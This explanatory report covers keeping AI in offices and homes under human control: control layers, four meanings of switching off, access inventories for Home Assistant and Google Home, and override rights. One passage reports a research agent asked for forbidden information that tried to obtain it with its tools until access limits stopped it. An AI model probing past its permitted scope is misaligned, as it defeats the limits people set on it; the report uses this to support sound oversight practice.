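# Keeping AI in buildings under human control: overruling it, auditing it and switching it off

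## How AI runs a building, and what it means to stop it

Ambient AI is AI that senses and acts through devices spread around a building, with no single body or console. It reads thermometers, motion detectors, electricity meters and cameras. It acts through actuators, the parts that change something physical, such as a valve, fan, lock or relay. In offices, shops and schools, it mostly works through the building automation system, the networked controllers that run heating, ventilation, lighting and similar equipment. In a home, it may work through a hub, a phone app and several companies' cloud services at once.

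Owners of large buildings use AI mainly to save energy. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) uses roughly $1 trillion of energy a year and produces about 15% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, according to Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues (2026) in *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives*. Householders tend to use AI because they would rather ask for something in ordinary words than assemble rules and dashboards by hand, as Haddadi (2026) observes in *HearthNet*.

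Stopping such a system is harder than stopping a lift. The software that chooses the temperature may run in a distant data centre, and its command passes through several computers on the way to the fan, each of which can keep running if the one above it stops. "Switching it off" can therefore mean several different acts, including some that leave the AI running and others that leave the people in the building without heat.

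### Two example buildings

Two invented buildings supply the worked examples from here on.

The office floor has one air handler, a machine that filters air, heats or cools it and blows it into ducts. The ducts feed 20 air-supply boxes, each with a motorised damper that controls how much air enters one room or zone. Every 15 minutes a cloud optimiser writes new setpoints, the target values that controllers try to hold. If it writes one to every box, that makes 1,920 setpoints a day, too many for anyone to check by eye. The floor's occupants work there, and an operator is employed to run its systems. This arrangement is ordinary. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference plant a Canadian college building where one of ten air handlers feeds seven such boxes, which serve six classrooms and an office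 area.

The shared house has 30 connected devices and four occupants: two adults, a child and a lodger. A hub links the devices, and the hub's vendor supplies an assistant. One of the adults has also connected an outside agent, which is a program from another company. It is built on a language model, and it chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the meeting room on the office floor has reached 24 °C and someone asks for it to be cooler.

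The lowest level of the system consists of a temperature sensor on the wall and a damper motor above the ceiling, neither of which computes anything. If every controller were removed, the sensor would still produce readings, but nothing would use them, and the damper would stay wherever its spring or last command had put it.

The field controller is a small computer beside the equipment that drives the equipment's actuators. It compares 24 °C with the setpoint and opens the damper to let in more cold air. That lowers the pressure in the shared duct, so a separate control loop at the air handler speeds up the fan, while another adjusts the valve on the cooling coil to keep the supply air cold (about 13 °C in one configuration that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe). One room's temperature has now changed how machinery serving 20 zones runs, without any AI involved. If the computer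 above the field controller fails, the controller can typically keep holding the last setpoint it received, but it loses anything that arrives over the network, such as the schedule and the outdoor temperature.

The computer above the field controllers is the supervisory controller, which sends them their setpoints and schedules. In a home, the hub does this job. A typical timetable in the same review sets the heating to 21 °C from 7 am to 10 pm and to about 16 °C overnight. A supervisory controller can run a floor on such a timetable indefinitely without a cloud service. When the AI stops, conventional control takes over, which is called fallback control. The supervisory controller then either returns to the timetable or keeps the optimiser's last values, depending on how the installer configured the fallback.

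Next comes the cloud optimiser. Dierking and colleagues give a compact example of what such software calculates. It takes the current temperature, a price forecast and the comfort limits, and plans temperatures T(1), T(2) and so on for the hours ahead. The plan minimises the sum of c(k) × T(k), while keeping each temperature between a minimum and a maximum and capping how fast it may change. The software sends only the first value to the building as a setpoint, then measures again and replans. For cooling, with equipment of constant efficiency, the weight on each temperature is

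c(k) = a × p(k) − p(k−1), where a = exp(−Δt/τ).

Here p is the electricity price in each interval, Δt is the interval's length and τ is the building's time constant, the time it takes to get 63% of the way to a new steady temperature. When the price is flat, c(k) is negative, and the cheapest plan is the warmest one the limits allow. Just before a more expensive period, c(k) becomes positive. Dierking and colleagues use a nine-hour time constant for a house and a tariff that rises from $0.143 to $0.214 per kilowatt-hour at 5 pm. With quarter-hour steps, the weight on the 5 pm temperature is 0.97 × 0.214 − 0.143, or about +0.065, so the software cools the rooms late in the afternoon without anyone asking it to.

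The meeting room's request affects this calculation only if it lowers the room's maximum temperature. If the occupant changes only the setpoint, the next run, at most 15 minutes later, may restore the warmer value.

In the shared house, an occupant can type the same words to the outside agent at the top. The agent turns them into a command through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that lets agents read data and use tools. The hub then passes a lower setpoint to the thermostat, which combines sensor and field controller in one device. If the agent's provider has an outage, the vendor's assistant, the hub and the thermostat all keep working, and anyone can still turn the heating down by hand at the wall.

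People can misjudge what an outage would disable if they go by where the software runs. Haddadi's prototype runs several agents on the hub and controls devices from inside the house, but it uses hosted services for language-model reasoning. If the internet failed, the prototype would stay connected to the devices but could not interpret new requests.

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues conclude that the physical loop stays the same wherever AI attaches to it, and they describe four places where it can attach. AI can tune the settings of an existing controller, supply setpoints and schedules from above, share the work with model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building, or replace the controller. On the office floor, each layer survives the loss of the one above because the AI only supplies setpoints. If AI has replaced the field controller's logic, no layer beneath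 it is holding the temperature, so a person cannot safely stop it until a conventional controller is ready to take over.

### Optimisers, rules and agents

People use "smart building" for three rather different things, and a stop control that suits one can fail on another.

**Optimisers** rewrite setpoints in commercial buildings, as on the office floor. They are already in use, though the best-known figures come from the companies involved. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that software from BrainBox AI cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery fulfilment sites, with deployment planned across more than 30. Trane Technologies, the equipment maker that owns BrainBox AI, now also sells AI control as part of its own building automation system and advertises that customers need no additional equipment.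 This is convenient for buyers, but it leaves them no separate device to unplug when they want to stop the AI.

Researchers outside the companies describe adoption as limited. Dierking and colleagues blame the cost of fitting advanced control to each building, which takes detailed models, careful tuning and large datasets. Doubt about the savings may also play a part. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, report that of 80 papers on field demonstrations in commercial buildings, only 34 covered tests that controlled a whole building. None of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat moving between the test rooms and neighbouring rooms. In their own simulation of a cold week, letting one zone run cooler appeared to save $1.83, but heating the zone next door cost $1.21 more, so the true saving was $0.62. Heat also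 moves between rooms when a person overrules the AI, so changing one room's temperature changes how much work the equipment does for the rooms around it.

**Rule-based device networks** follow fixed instructions, such as turning off the lights when a room has been still for 20 minutes. Traditional building automation works this way, using handcrafted rules that engineers commission once and rarely update, according to *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026). The paper's typical building has heating equipment from the 1990s on one communication standard, lighting from 2010 on another and newer sensors on a third, none designed to communicate with the others. A stop command sent over one network will not reach the others unless someone connects them.

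The Lighting Controls Association's *DOE Profiles National Building Stock* concludes from a 2018 US government survey that most commercial buildings and floorspace had no lighting automation, and that under 1% of buildings automatically controlled plugged-in appliances. The figures are old, but buildings change slowly, and the median building in the survey was 36 years old.

**Home agents** built on language models are the newest of the three. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, describes a move from parsing single commands to combining many abilities, such as controlling devices, setting up automations, remembering a household's preferences and reasoning about its constraints. These agents are less predictable than rules. A rule does the same thing every time its trigger occurs, and deleting the rule ends the behaviour, but a language model can respond differently to the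 same request. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists this inconsistency, along with delay and cost, among the reasons that device control through language models is unreliable. Its remedy is to have the agent store and reuse subtasks it has already worked out, which makes it behave a little more like a set of rules.

### What researchers have tested and what households can connect

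There is little published evidence on language models in heating and ventilation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 142 database records. Four reached pilot level, meaning a short deployment in a real building with measured results, but two of those report the same project, so there were only three deployments. None of the studies reported sustained operation. The reviewers judged three studies to be near practical use and the other 63 fit only for research. Of the 15 studies on control, the area that matters most here, 12 took place entirely in simulation.

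The strongest pilot, Office-in-the-Loop, ran in a real office for about seven and a half weeks over two periods. A model received overhead heat maps, sensor readings and comments from the people working there, and issued setpoints. The project reported energy savings of 47.9%, but the result comes from one office and doesn't cover a full year of weather.

Neubauer and colleagues also sorted the studies by who acts on the model's output. A model may provide advice to a person who decides, produce something that a person reviews, control low-stakes equipment directly, or control safety-critical equipment directly. None of the studies fell into the last category. A person can stop an advisory model by ignoring it, but a system that writes its own setpoints keeps acting until somebody intervenes. Even an optimiser can be advisory. Dierking and colleagues note that software could draw up a setpoint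 schedule once a day for an operator to screen before it takes effect.

Consumer products have moved faster. On 16 September 2026 Google announced Home MCP, which lets outside agents read and control a Google Home. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that any agent that supports the protocol can connect and that Google named four: Antigravity, Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw. A connected agent has access to the home's devices, including doorbells, thermostats and light bulbs, and to their event history. It can summarise camera footage, count the loads of laundry run in a week, or speak through a loudspeaker when it finishes a task, but it cannot unlock doors. Google warns in its documentation that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

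Google offered early access only in English and only to US subscribers on its $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan. Bonk (2026), in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*, reported that they would get it "in the coming weeks". To set it up, users must create a project on Google's developer platform and configure credentials by hand. Home Assistant, a widely used home hub, can also be connected to ChatGPT or Claude, as its *Model Context Protocol* page explains. Homey, another home platform, offers a similar connection, which it describes as "for the brave" for now.

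Neubauer and colleagues' counts are compatible with Google's launch. Their review stops at the end of March 2026 and excludes preprints and vendors' demonstrations, so it could not have counted a product like Home MCP. The launch does not show how many households have connected an agent or how well the agents behave. Still, a household that lets an agent run its heating is ahead of the published evidence, and it needs a working stop more than an office does if the office's optimiser only makes small changes to setpoints within limits.

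### Four things "switch it off" can mean

A person who wants the AI to stop may want any of four things.

| Act | On the office floor | In the shared house | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrule one action | An occupant sets the meeting room to 21 °C for two hours | The lodger turns down the bedroom heating | The AI controls everything else, and this room again when the override ends |
| Pause the AI | The operator suspends the optimiser's commands until Monday | An adult puts the outside agent on hold for the evening | The AI keeps its access and may go on reading sensors |
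| Revoke its access | The operator disables the account that the cloud service uses | An adult withdraws the agent's authorisation | The AI still runs elsewhere; the settings it made stay in place |
| Cut power | The operator shuts down the computer that relays the AI's commands | Someone unplugs the hub | Anything with its own power and its own route to the network |

Overruling the AI is the form of control people will want most often. An override is a human command that replaces the AI's command for one device, one room or one period, without affecting the rest of the system. Where a building has no good override, people tend to switch the AI off altogether. Zech and colleagues, drawing on two projects on AI in building operation, say that flickering lights or swings in temperature damage trust even after the fault is corrected, and that this often leads operators to disable the system.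 An operator who can overrule the AI in a single room for an afternoon might leave it running everywhere else.

Pausing the AI stops it from making new decisions, but commands it has already sent may still be on their way. A setpoint that left the cloud two seconds before the pause can arrive after it and take effect. Haddadi's prototype deals with this by checking each command before a device acts on it and rejecting any that are stale or unauthorised.

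Revoking means withdrawing the AI's permission to read from devices or command them. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a test home designed to let the user grant or withdraw access instantly, with an agent limited to a short list of hand-written tools. The test home combined dummy devices with real ones, such as a smart light, and deliberately excluded anything critical. The paper therefore shows how one might build the control but offers little evidence about using it on a boiler or a lock.

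Revoking an AI's authorisation affects only that AI and does not undo what it has already done. In the shared house, withdrawing the outside agent's authorisation does not affect the vendor's assistant, which has its own. If the agent has set up an automation on the hub to lower the blinds at noon, the hub will keep lowering them every day after the agent loses access, because the automation is now an ordinary rule.

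Most people picture cutting the power, which is the bluntest of the four. Nobody on the office floor can unplug a data centre. The operator can unplug the supervisory controller, but that removes the schedules along with the AI. In the house, unplugging the hub disconnects every device that depends on it, but any device that connects directly to its maker's cloud over the home Wi-Fi still takes commands from there.

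### Stopping the AI is not stopping the equipment

All four acts concern the AI. None of them reliably stops a fan, a pump or a heater, and usually nobody wants that.

A cold night in the shared house shows the difference. If an adult revokes the agent's access, the thermostat goes on holding its setpoint and nobody notices a change. If the same adult switches off the heating at the fuse box, the house begins to cool towards the outdoor temperature along the curve

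T(t) = T_out + (T_start − T_out) × exp(−t/τ).

Dierking and colleagues' time constant of about nine hours is an average from more than 2,000 homes. At that rate, a house that starts at 21 °C when it is 0 °C outside cools to about 19 °C after one hour and below 9 °C after eight. This estimate is rough, because it leaves out the warmth of people and appliances and the average comes from summer conditions, but it gives a fair idea of how long occupants have before a heating shutdown becomes a problem in itself. Zech and colleagues say serious failures in buildings are rare partly because temperatures change slowly and partly because safety interlocks block dangerous combinations of equipment states, whatever the software commands.

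Sometimes the equipment itself has to stop. If the air handler on the office floor starts to smell of burning, pausing the optimiser won't stop the fan, because the field controller will keep it running to hold the duct pressure. The operator needs to use the fan's own isolating switch. This also cuts off fresh air to all 20 zones, so the operator may have to clear the floor if the repair takes long.

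Every piece of equipment therefore needs a safe state, which is the condition it should go into when control is lost. The safe state is often not "off". For example, a heating valve may have to stay partly open in a frost to keep the pipes from freezing.

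## Listing what the AI can sense, move and change

People need a list of the equipment the AI can affect before they can choose a safe state for each piece. Starting at the equipment and working back to whatever controls it gives a more reliable list than the AI's settings page, which shows only the devices connected to that program. The settings page leaves out equipment that the AI moves indirectly and any other programs that can command the same devices.

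### Working back from the actuators

The first step is to walk through the building and write down every actuator, including those that no app shows. The next is to find the computer that drives each one, then whatever can send commands to that computer, and so on until every branch ends at a person or a company. Each complete route is a command path. The list should include each program's name and the account it uses, because the account carries the permissions and is what somebody will have to disable later.

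The damper that serves the meeting room on the office floor can have five command paths. The timetable, the operator's login and the cloud optimiser's account can all change the setpoints that its field controller follows. The company that installed the system may also have a remote-support account, and a technician may be able to bypass everything by plugging a laptop into the field controller.

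Working back also reveals equipment that is not listed in the optimiser's settings. The optimiser has permission to write 20 setpoints, one for each air-supply box. But the air handler's fan and cooling valve respond whenever the dampers move, so the optimiser affects at least 22 actuators, including two it has no permission to command.

The list should next cover sensors, recording which programs can read each one, whether its readings leave the building, and which actuators depend on it, since a faulty thermometer can open a damper just as a command can. It should then include stored schedules and automations, because they keep issuing commands when no person or AI is active. Each of these entries should name whoever created the schedule or automation.

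Finally, the list needs separate entries showing who can create new automations, add devices or give another program access, because an automation keeps running after the program that wrote it loses access.

Nijhof (2026) announced in *2026.9* that the activity log in the home software Home Assistant now shows why something changed as well as what changed. A week of that log may reveal a program that the walk-through missed, but only if the program has already acted.

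### Grading each entry

How closely people need to guard an entry depends on how soon a wrong command could cause harm and whether another command could undo it. Three grades are enough for most buildings. An entry is graded low if the harm is slight and a second command reverses it. It is medium if people have hours to react but delay could cause lasting damage. It is high if serious harm could follow within minutes, or if no command can undo the harm.

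Blinds are low risk. Heating is medium risk in winter, because a house takes hours to become dangerously cold, but turning the heating back on will not repair a frozen pipe that has burst. A front-door lock is high risk, even though it can lock again in a second, because relocking it does not bring back anything stolen.

Access to readings also needs a grade, because camera footage can leave a house in seconds and nobody can reliably get it back. The right to create automations gets the highest grade of any device those automations could command.

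Identical devices can have different grades. A bedroom lamp gets a low grade, but the same lamp above a staircase gets a high one if somebody might be on the stairs when it goes out. A smart plug's grade changes when someone swaps a radio for a heater, so it is safer to grade every smart plug as high.

### How Home Assistant grants access

Home Assistant groups the tools it offers to agents into sets. One set, Device control, gives an agent the same tools as the platform's voice assistant, Assist, and covers only the entities that the household has exposed to Assist. (An entity is a single thing that the software can read or command, such as a lamp or a temperature reading, and one device may have several.) Another set, also called Home Assistant, lets an agent read all entities, logs and history and perform any action.

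Home Assistant gives agents broad access by default. An agent normally connects through a main web address that offers every set of tools, including sets that come with later additions to the system. A read-only option limits the agent to tools marked as changing nothing, but it is off by default. Whoever connects the agent must, by default, sign in with an administrator account. This limits who can connect an agent, but it also gives the agent an administrator's powers.

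Each set of tools also has its own address. The main address's settings don't apply to these individual addresses, which are never read-only. An adult could switch on the read-only option and wrongly assume that the agent can no longer change anything, when it can still do so through an individual address. All of these addresses except the one for Device control require an administrator account, so it is safer to give the agent an ordinary account and the Device control address.

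Claude also asks the user for permission before it calls any of the tools, according to Home Assistant's instructions. That protection is part of Claude, so a household cannot count on it with a different agent.

The list of exposed entities determines which devices the assistant can control. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* describes the list as a way to prevent voice commands from inadvertently operating sensitive devices, such as locks and garage doors. Some users have found that the defaults don't achieve this. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, expected neither of two door locks to be exposed to Assist but found that one was. A user who posted *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* on the same forum reported more than 300 entities exposed by default. These individual complaints cannot show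 how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to read the list before relying on it.

### How Google Home grants access

Google Home grants access mainly by device type. When someone connects an outside app, a consent screen lets them choose which home and devices it may use. If they just tap "Allow", the app gets every device of the types it has registered for and will link automatically to any added later, according to Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*.

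For sensitive types of device, such as locks, the person can choose which individual devices to share with the app. If they withhold even one lock, the app will not link automatically to new locks. According to Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*, a developer must complete a certification on handling data securely before its app can ask for access to sensitive devices.

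The devices an app can reach also depend on whether Google has verified it. Google's *Permissions API* limits a verified app to the device types that Google has approved for it. An unverified app, which developers use for testing with up to 100 registered users, gets all supported types and all the devices in the home. A householder who connects an agent through Home MCP has to set up a developer project personally. If Google treats that project as an unverified app, access can't be limited to certain device types, which would fit Constantin's report that a connected agent reaches every device.

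Google bars these agents from unlocking doors but has no such general ban for ordinary apps. It gives the example of a holiday-rental app that unlocks a home for guests. An app may therefore still be able to send commands to a lock that no agent can open.

Apps can also create, schedule and delete automations for the devices they have access to. Google checks an app's permissions when the app creates an automation and again when the automation runs. But if a spoken phrase triggers the automation, the app needs no permission for the device that picks up the phrase. The inventory should list that device as a trigger even if the app's permissions do not include it.

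Only some people in a home can open these routes. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* (2025) describes two roles, Admin and Member, of which only Admins can add people or devices, or share devices with outside services. If the adults in the shared house make the lodger a Member, the lodger cannot connect a second agent to the whole house.

### Why access tends to widen

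A short list is more convenient for everyday commands. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* advises exposing only the entities that people will use, citing speed and cost, because a language model has to process every extra name with each request.

Maintenance, however, is a reason to give an agent wider access. Bhutani (2026), in *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, describes connecting Claude to a home server because the system had filled up with orphaned entities, duplicate integrations and broken automations. An agent that can see only a few lamps cannot fix these problems. Connecting an agent is also getting easier. Nijhof (2026), in *2026.10*, announced a one-click way to do this.

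Christopher Terrazas and Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez of Oregon State University built a test home for *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*. They decided against Home Assistant's Assist interface, which confines a model to exposed entities, because its scope was "very limited" and excluded all administrative tasks. Instead they wrote tools that used Home Assistant's general programming interface, which also manages integrations and automations. They gave the agent a temporary token that simulated a privileged user's access, but blocked its access to the operating system and network settings.

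That boundary held when the researchers asked the agent for information from the forbidden areas. The agent showed no reluctance and tried to get the information with the tools it had, but its limited access stopped it. An inventory should therefore record everything an agent's account and tools permit, including anything its instructions tell it to avoid.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also measured how well six language models did the work. One set of tasks came from HomeBench, a collection of 175,000 smart-home test cases. They chose its hardest category, requests that mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices. The best model in the original tests had succeeded on 38% of these. The researchers ran each model on 250 of the requests in four ways: unmodified, with prompts optimised on training examples, in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing called ReAct, and in Reflexion,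 a version of that loop that adds self-criticism. The F1 score combines the share of the model's commands that were correct with the share of the correct commands that it gave.

A Grok model with optimised prompts scored highest, at 89.9%, and Gemma 2 27B in the ReAct loop scored lowest, at 27.7%. Both loops lowered the scores of five of the six models, though mostly by less than the 6.2-point margin of error. Even the best result includes a fair number of wrong or missing commands, which are much less tolerable for locks than for lamps.

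The other set contained 25 test cases about recovering from trouble, such as power failures, cloud outages and sensors that disagree. No model scored above 48.6% with any method. Averaged over the six models, ReAct scored 0.2 points higher than the unmodified models and Reflexion 1.1 points lower, while the margins of error on individual scores were about 5 to 10 points. These results barely support the paper's conclusion that the agent loops generally beat unmodified models on these tasks.

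The main reason to give an agent wide access is to let it handle repairs and recovery, but the stronger models in this experiment did far worse on these tasks than on ordinary commands. The test was small, and the researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so more capable models may do better. A household can grant wide access for a single repair and withdraw it afterwards, which is easier to justify than leaving it in place all year.

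### Counting the paths in the shared house

Twenty-six of the 30 devices in the shared house contain actuators. The other four are two cameras and two motion sensors. Suppose that all four occupants' accounts and the vendor's assistant can command all 26, and that ten of the 26 can also take commands through an account with their maker.

The outside agent starts with full access. It can command each actuator directly or by writing an automation on the hub. The household then limits the agent to direct control of the room lights, blinds and heating.

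| Devices | Grade | Paths from occupants, assistant and makers | Agent's paths with full access | Agent's paths after narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 room lights | Low | 55 | 22 | 11 |
| 1 stair light | High | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 blinds | Low | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Thermostat and 3 radiator valves | Medium | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 smart plugs | High | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 oven | High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 door locks | High | 12 | 4 | 0 |
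| 2 cameras and 2 motion sensors | High | None | Reads all four | Reads none |
| **Total command paths** | | **140** | **52** | **19** |

The number of command paths in the house falls from 192 to 159, a drop of only about a sixth, because most belong to people and the vendor's assistant. But the agent loses all 14 of its paths to high-grade actuators and can no longer view the cameras. The 19 paths it keeps still need protection, because an attacker who deceives the agent can misuse any tool it has.

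The platform affects how closely a household can match this plan. On Home Assistant, the adults would expose only the 19 chosen devices and connect the agent through Device control. Assist uses the same list of exposed devices, so if the vendor's assistant were Assist, it would also lose access to the other seven devices, and the total would fall to 152.

Google's rules for apps allow less precise control. Lights are not a sensitive type, so the adults could not withhold the stair light while sharing the other lights. An app with access to the lights, blinds and heating could also write automations for them. Under the same plan, it would still have 20 devices and 40 paths.

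### What inventories usually miss

Old phones and permissions granted by other people are easy to forget. Google lets a home's manager remove an app's access from a particular "controller", such as a phone that the household no longer has. The Google Home app is the better place to check permissions because it shows the whole home. A manager's own Google Account page doesn't show permissions that other managers granted, and removing an app there leaves other members' links in place. Google warns that changes such as removing a person can take up to five minutes to take effect, so it is worth waiting before testing the result.

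An agent may also be able to reach a device through the maker's own service. If the adults remove the oven from the agent's permissions on the hub, but one of them later connects the agent to the oven maker's service, the agent can reach the oven again and the hub's settings will not show it. Duplicate integrations of the kind Bhutani describes can cause similar trouble, because the same lamp may appear twice under different names, and someone who blocks one entry may leave the other working.

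In commercial buildings, vendor access is the item most often missing from the list. The operator should ask the installer and each equipment maker for a written list of their remote accounts, including those they use only for support. Where the AI comes as part of the building automation system, the operator should also ask whether it has its own account. If it shares one with the system's ordinary functions, disabling that account could stop the schedules as well as the AI.

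Some new devices become accessible automatically. Google's app permissions can extend to a new lamp without anyone approving the change. In an older request on Home Assistant's forum, *Assist*, a user complained that the software exposed newly added entities to the voice assistant by default. An inventory can therefore go out of date as soon as someone installs a light bulb. The household should check it again after adding a device, replacing a phone or installing a major software update, and on the day a lodger moves out.

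## Deciding who may overrule the AI

Even after the adults in the shared house narrow the agent's access, 159 command paths remain, 104 of which belong to the four occupants. Sooner or later two of those people will want different settings on the same radiator. They need to agree beforehand whose command prevails, over which devices and for how long.

### What counts as control

Much of the thinking about who may overrule an AI began in a debate over weapons. Campaigners and diplomats wanted "meaningful human control" over machines that select their own targets, but the phrase had no agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any autonomous system must meet to be under such control.

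To satisfy tracking, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and its behaviour must change if those reasons or the facts change. This applies however many layers of software separate the person from the effect. A system can give the right answers for a while and still fail this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. The rule that turns off the lights after 20 minutes without movement has a similar flaw, because it responds to movement rather than to people and so leaves a quiet reader in the dark.

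Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

Putting a person in the loop satisfies neither condition by itself. An operator who had to approve all 1,920 of the office optimiser's daily setpoints would have 45 seconds for each, even working around the clock, and would soon be approving them without looking. People also need to know the system's quirks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high, which misleads a new crew but not one that knows about the error. A thermostat that reads a degree high can likewise mislead a new lodger.

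In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the criticism that the concept is ill-defined and try to make it usable for engineers. One of their four proposals, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, is especially helpful in buildings. For example, if a manager will hold the night guard responsible for a freezing floor, the guard needs a login, some training and permission to act.

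Neither condition determines whose reasons should take priority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave that to be decided case by case, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends.

### Whether control requires an override

*Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* (Umbrello, 2020) applies both conditions to the home. A thermostat should follow people's reasons as closely as the technology permits. These include long-term ones, such as saving energy or obeying the law, as well as the immediate wish to be warmer.

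Umbrello imagines a homeowner, Mary, whose assistant buys three times her usual amount of broccoli. The order might reflect what she has been eating lately or the diet she logged in a fitness app, so it arguably tracks her reasons. But she finds out about it from her credit card bill. Umbrello argues that the purchase would be under more meaningful control if the assistant could explain it.

In 2019 a stranger spoke to an Alabama man's children through his Ring doorbell camera. More buttons in the app would not have helped the man, because he apparently did not understand that outsiders could get into the camera and may not have known about two-factor authentication.

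Umbrello concludes from such cases that more automation can bring more human control. A fully autonomous assistant could in principle be under meaningful human control even if nobody could intervene, as long as it followed people's reasons accurately and openly.

*Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence* (Brey, 2006) gives grounds for doubting that this would work in practice. Brey accepts that ambient intelligence can extend people's freedom. A room can respond to a word or a gesture, tell people more about their surroundings and take over chores without being asked. Disabled and older people may gain control over things they could not easily operate before.

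But the same technology can limit freedom. A device may guess wrong, or make people spend effort correcting it. It may serve a retailer, an insurer or the state as well as its user, and it may collect information that others can use against the user. Brey doubts that better software would solve all of this. People's preferences change, and people cannot foresee all of their own preferences. A device that nearly always guessed right might reason in ways its user could no longer follow.

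Language models make far better guesses than the software of 2006, but a thermostat still can't detect that someone has come home with a fever. Umbrello's assistant would need information about every relevant reason as it arose. An override lets people supply the reasons that the sensors miss, so it seems necessary in a building even if the philosophical definition doesn't require it. Brey reports a similar view from Jürgen Bohn and colleagues, who argue that designers should at least provide a manual override.

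### The lodger and the account holder

Brey points out that designers often assume a device has one user who also owns it. In the shared house, one adult holds the main account and pays the energy bill, and that account controls the radiator valve in the lodger's bedroom.

Suppose the account holder has told the agent to save money, and it keeps the lodger's bedroom at 16 °C. The account holder is in control, because the system follows their reasons and they understand it. But the lodger has the stronger claim over the room, because the lodger sleeps there. A fair division would let the lodger choose any temperature from 16 to 22 °C and let the adults set that range, which caps the cost. The lodger should also be able to pause the outside agent, because the hub and thermostat keep working without it.

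The living room is harder, because no one there has a better claim than anyone else. Brey expects a smart heating system to calculate some average of people's preferences. If the adults and the lodger want 19, 20 and 24 °C, the average is 21 °C. But the person who wants 24 °C can raise the average to 22 °C by claiming to want 27 °C. If the system used the middle value instead, it would choose 20 °C, and that person could not raise it by asking for more. The middle value does not reflect how badly one person may need warmth, so someone who is ill should be able to overrule it.

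### The night worker and the building manager

Suppose the office heating drops to its overnight setting of 16 °C at 10 pm, and an employee is working until midnight. The manager chose that setting because the floor is usually empty at that hour. That reason no longer applies when someone is there, so a system that lets the room go cold fails the tracking condition even though it follows the manager's timetable exactly.

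*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) tests a similar situation, in which a community centre turns its heating down at 8 pm but older people stay until 10 pm. With an override, staff can tell the system that the building is occupied, and it then maintains a minimum temperature. On one cold day, this cut the older people's discomfort from two hours to zero. Energy use rose by 77 kWh, or 1.1%, to 6,997.5 kWh.

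These figures come from a simulation with synthetic data, so they do not predict the cost in a real building. The override also made up for a bad timetable, which the manager could have corrected by turning the heating down two hours later. Overrides are more valuable on evenings that nobody could have planned for.

The cost also depends on the equipment. One person's request may start an air handler that serves 20 rooms. If three people work late in different rooms, one after another, their two-hour overrides could keep it running for six hours, but it would only need to run for two if they worked in one room at the same time. A manager could reasonably set aside a few rooms for late work and offer night overrides only there.

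### A right to override public systems

The community centre is one of three test cases for the Right-to-Override, a wider proposal that Mushkani published in September 2025. It would apply to building management, electricity demand and traffic signals that a city runs or contracts out. Duty engineers could stop an algorithm for up to four hours if they saw an immediate risk. A designated municipal controller could pause it for up to 72 hours when measurements crossed agreed limits. A civic board with community members could suspend it for up to 30 days over serious or persistent harm, and would have to give public notice and require a plan for reducing the harm.

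Any resident could request an override, but only the controller or the board could order the two longer kinds, so for most people this "right to override" is only a right to request one.

The limits cover safety, accessibility, quality of service and unequal treatment. Mushkani measures unequal treatment with a disparity ratio:

D = (harm to one group ÷ that group's baseline) / (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline).

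Suppose people in the office's north-facing rooms are too cold for 6 of their 40 working hours, and everyone else is too cold for 2. Then D is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, above the proposal's illustrative limit of 1.2.

When a measurement crosses its limit, the system switches to a fallback that engineers have already tested. In buildings, the fallback keeps occupied rooms between 20 and 24 °C and carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. It doesn't turn the heating down at night if people who need particular protection, such as seniors, are present.

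Mushkani pairs the right with an audit procedure. Before launch, operators and community groups work through possible failures and rehearse their responses. Engineers run the controller in "shadow mode", in which the equipment does not carry out its decisions, and the city then decides publicly whether to proceed. After launch, every override produces a log, a public notice and a report, and the civic board publishes annual statistics. City practitioners and community organisations helped to refine the rules but did not endorse any of the numerical limits, and field trials have not yet taken place.

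The proposal also includes a proof that if the fallback keeps the disparity within the limit at every step, the disparity stays within it over any longer period. The proof is wrong, as the office floor shows. Suppose everyone on the floor is uncomfortable half the time at night and never by day. The night staff and the day staff then fare equally at every moment. But if the night staff work nine of their ten hours at night, they are uncomfortable for 4.5 hours, while the day staff, who work one of their ten hours at night, are uncomfortable for half an hour. Over the day, D is 9. The proof holds only if the groups' baselines stay in the same proportion throughout, so anyone using this measure should calculate it over weeks as well as hours.

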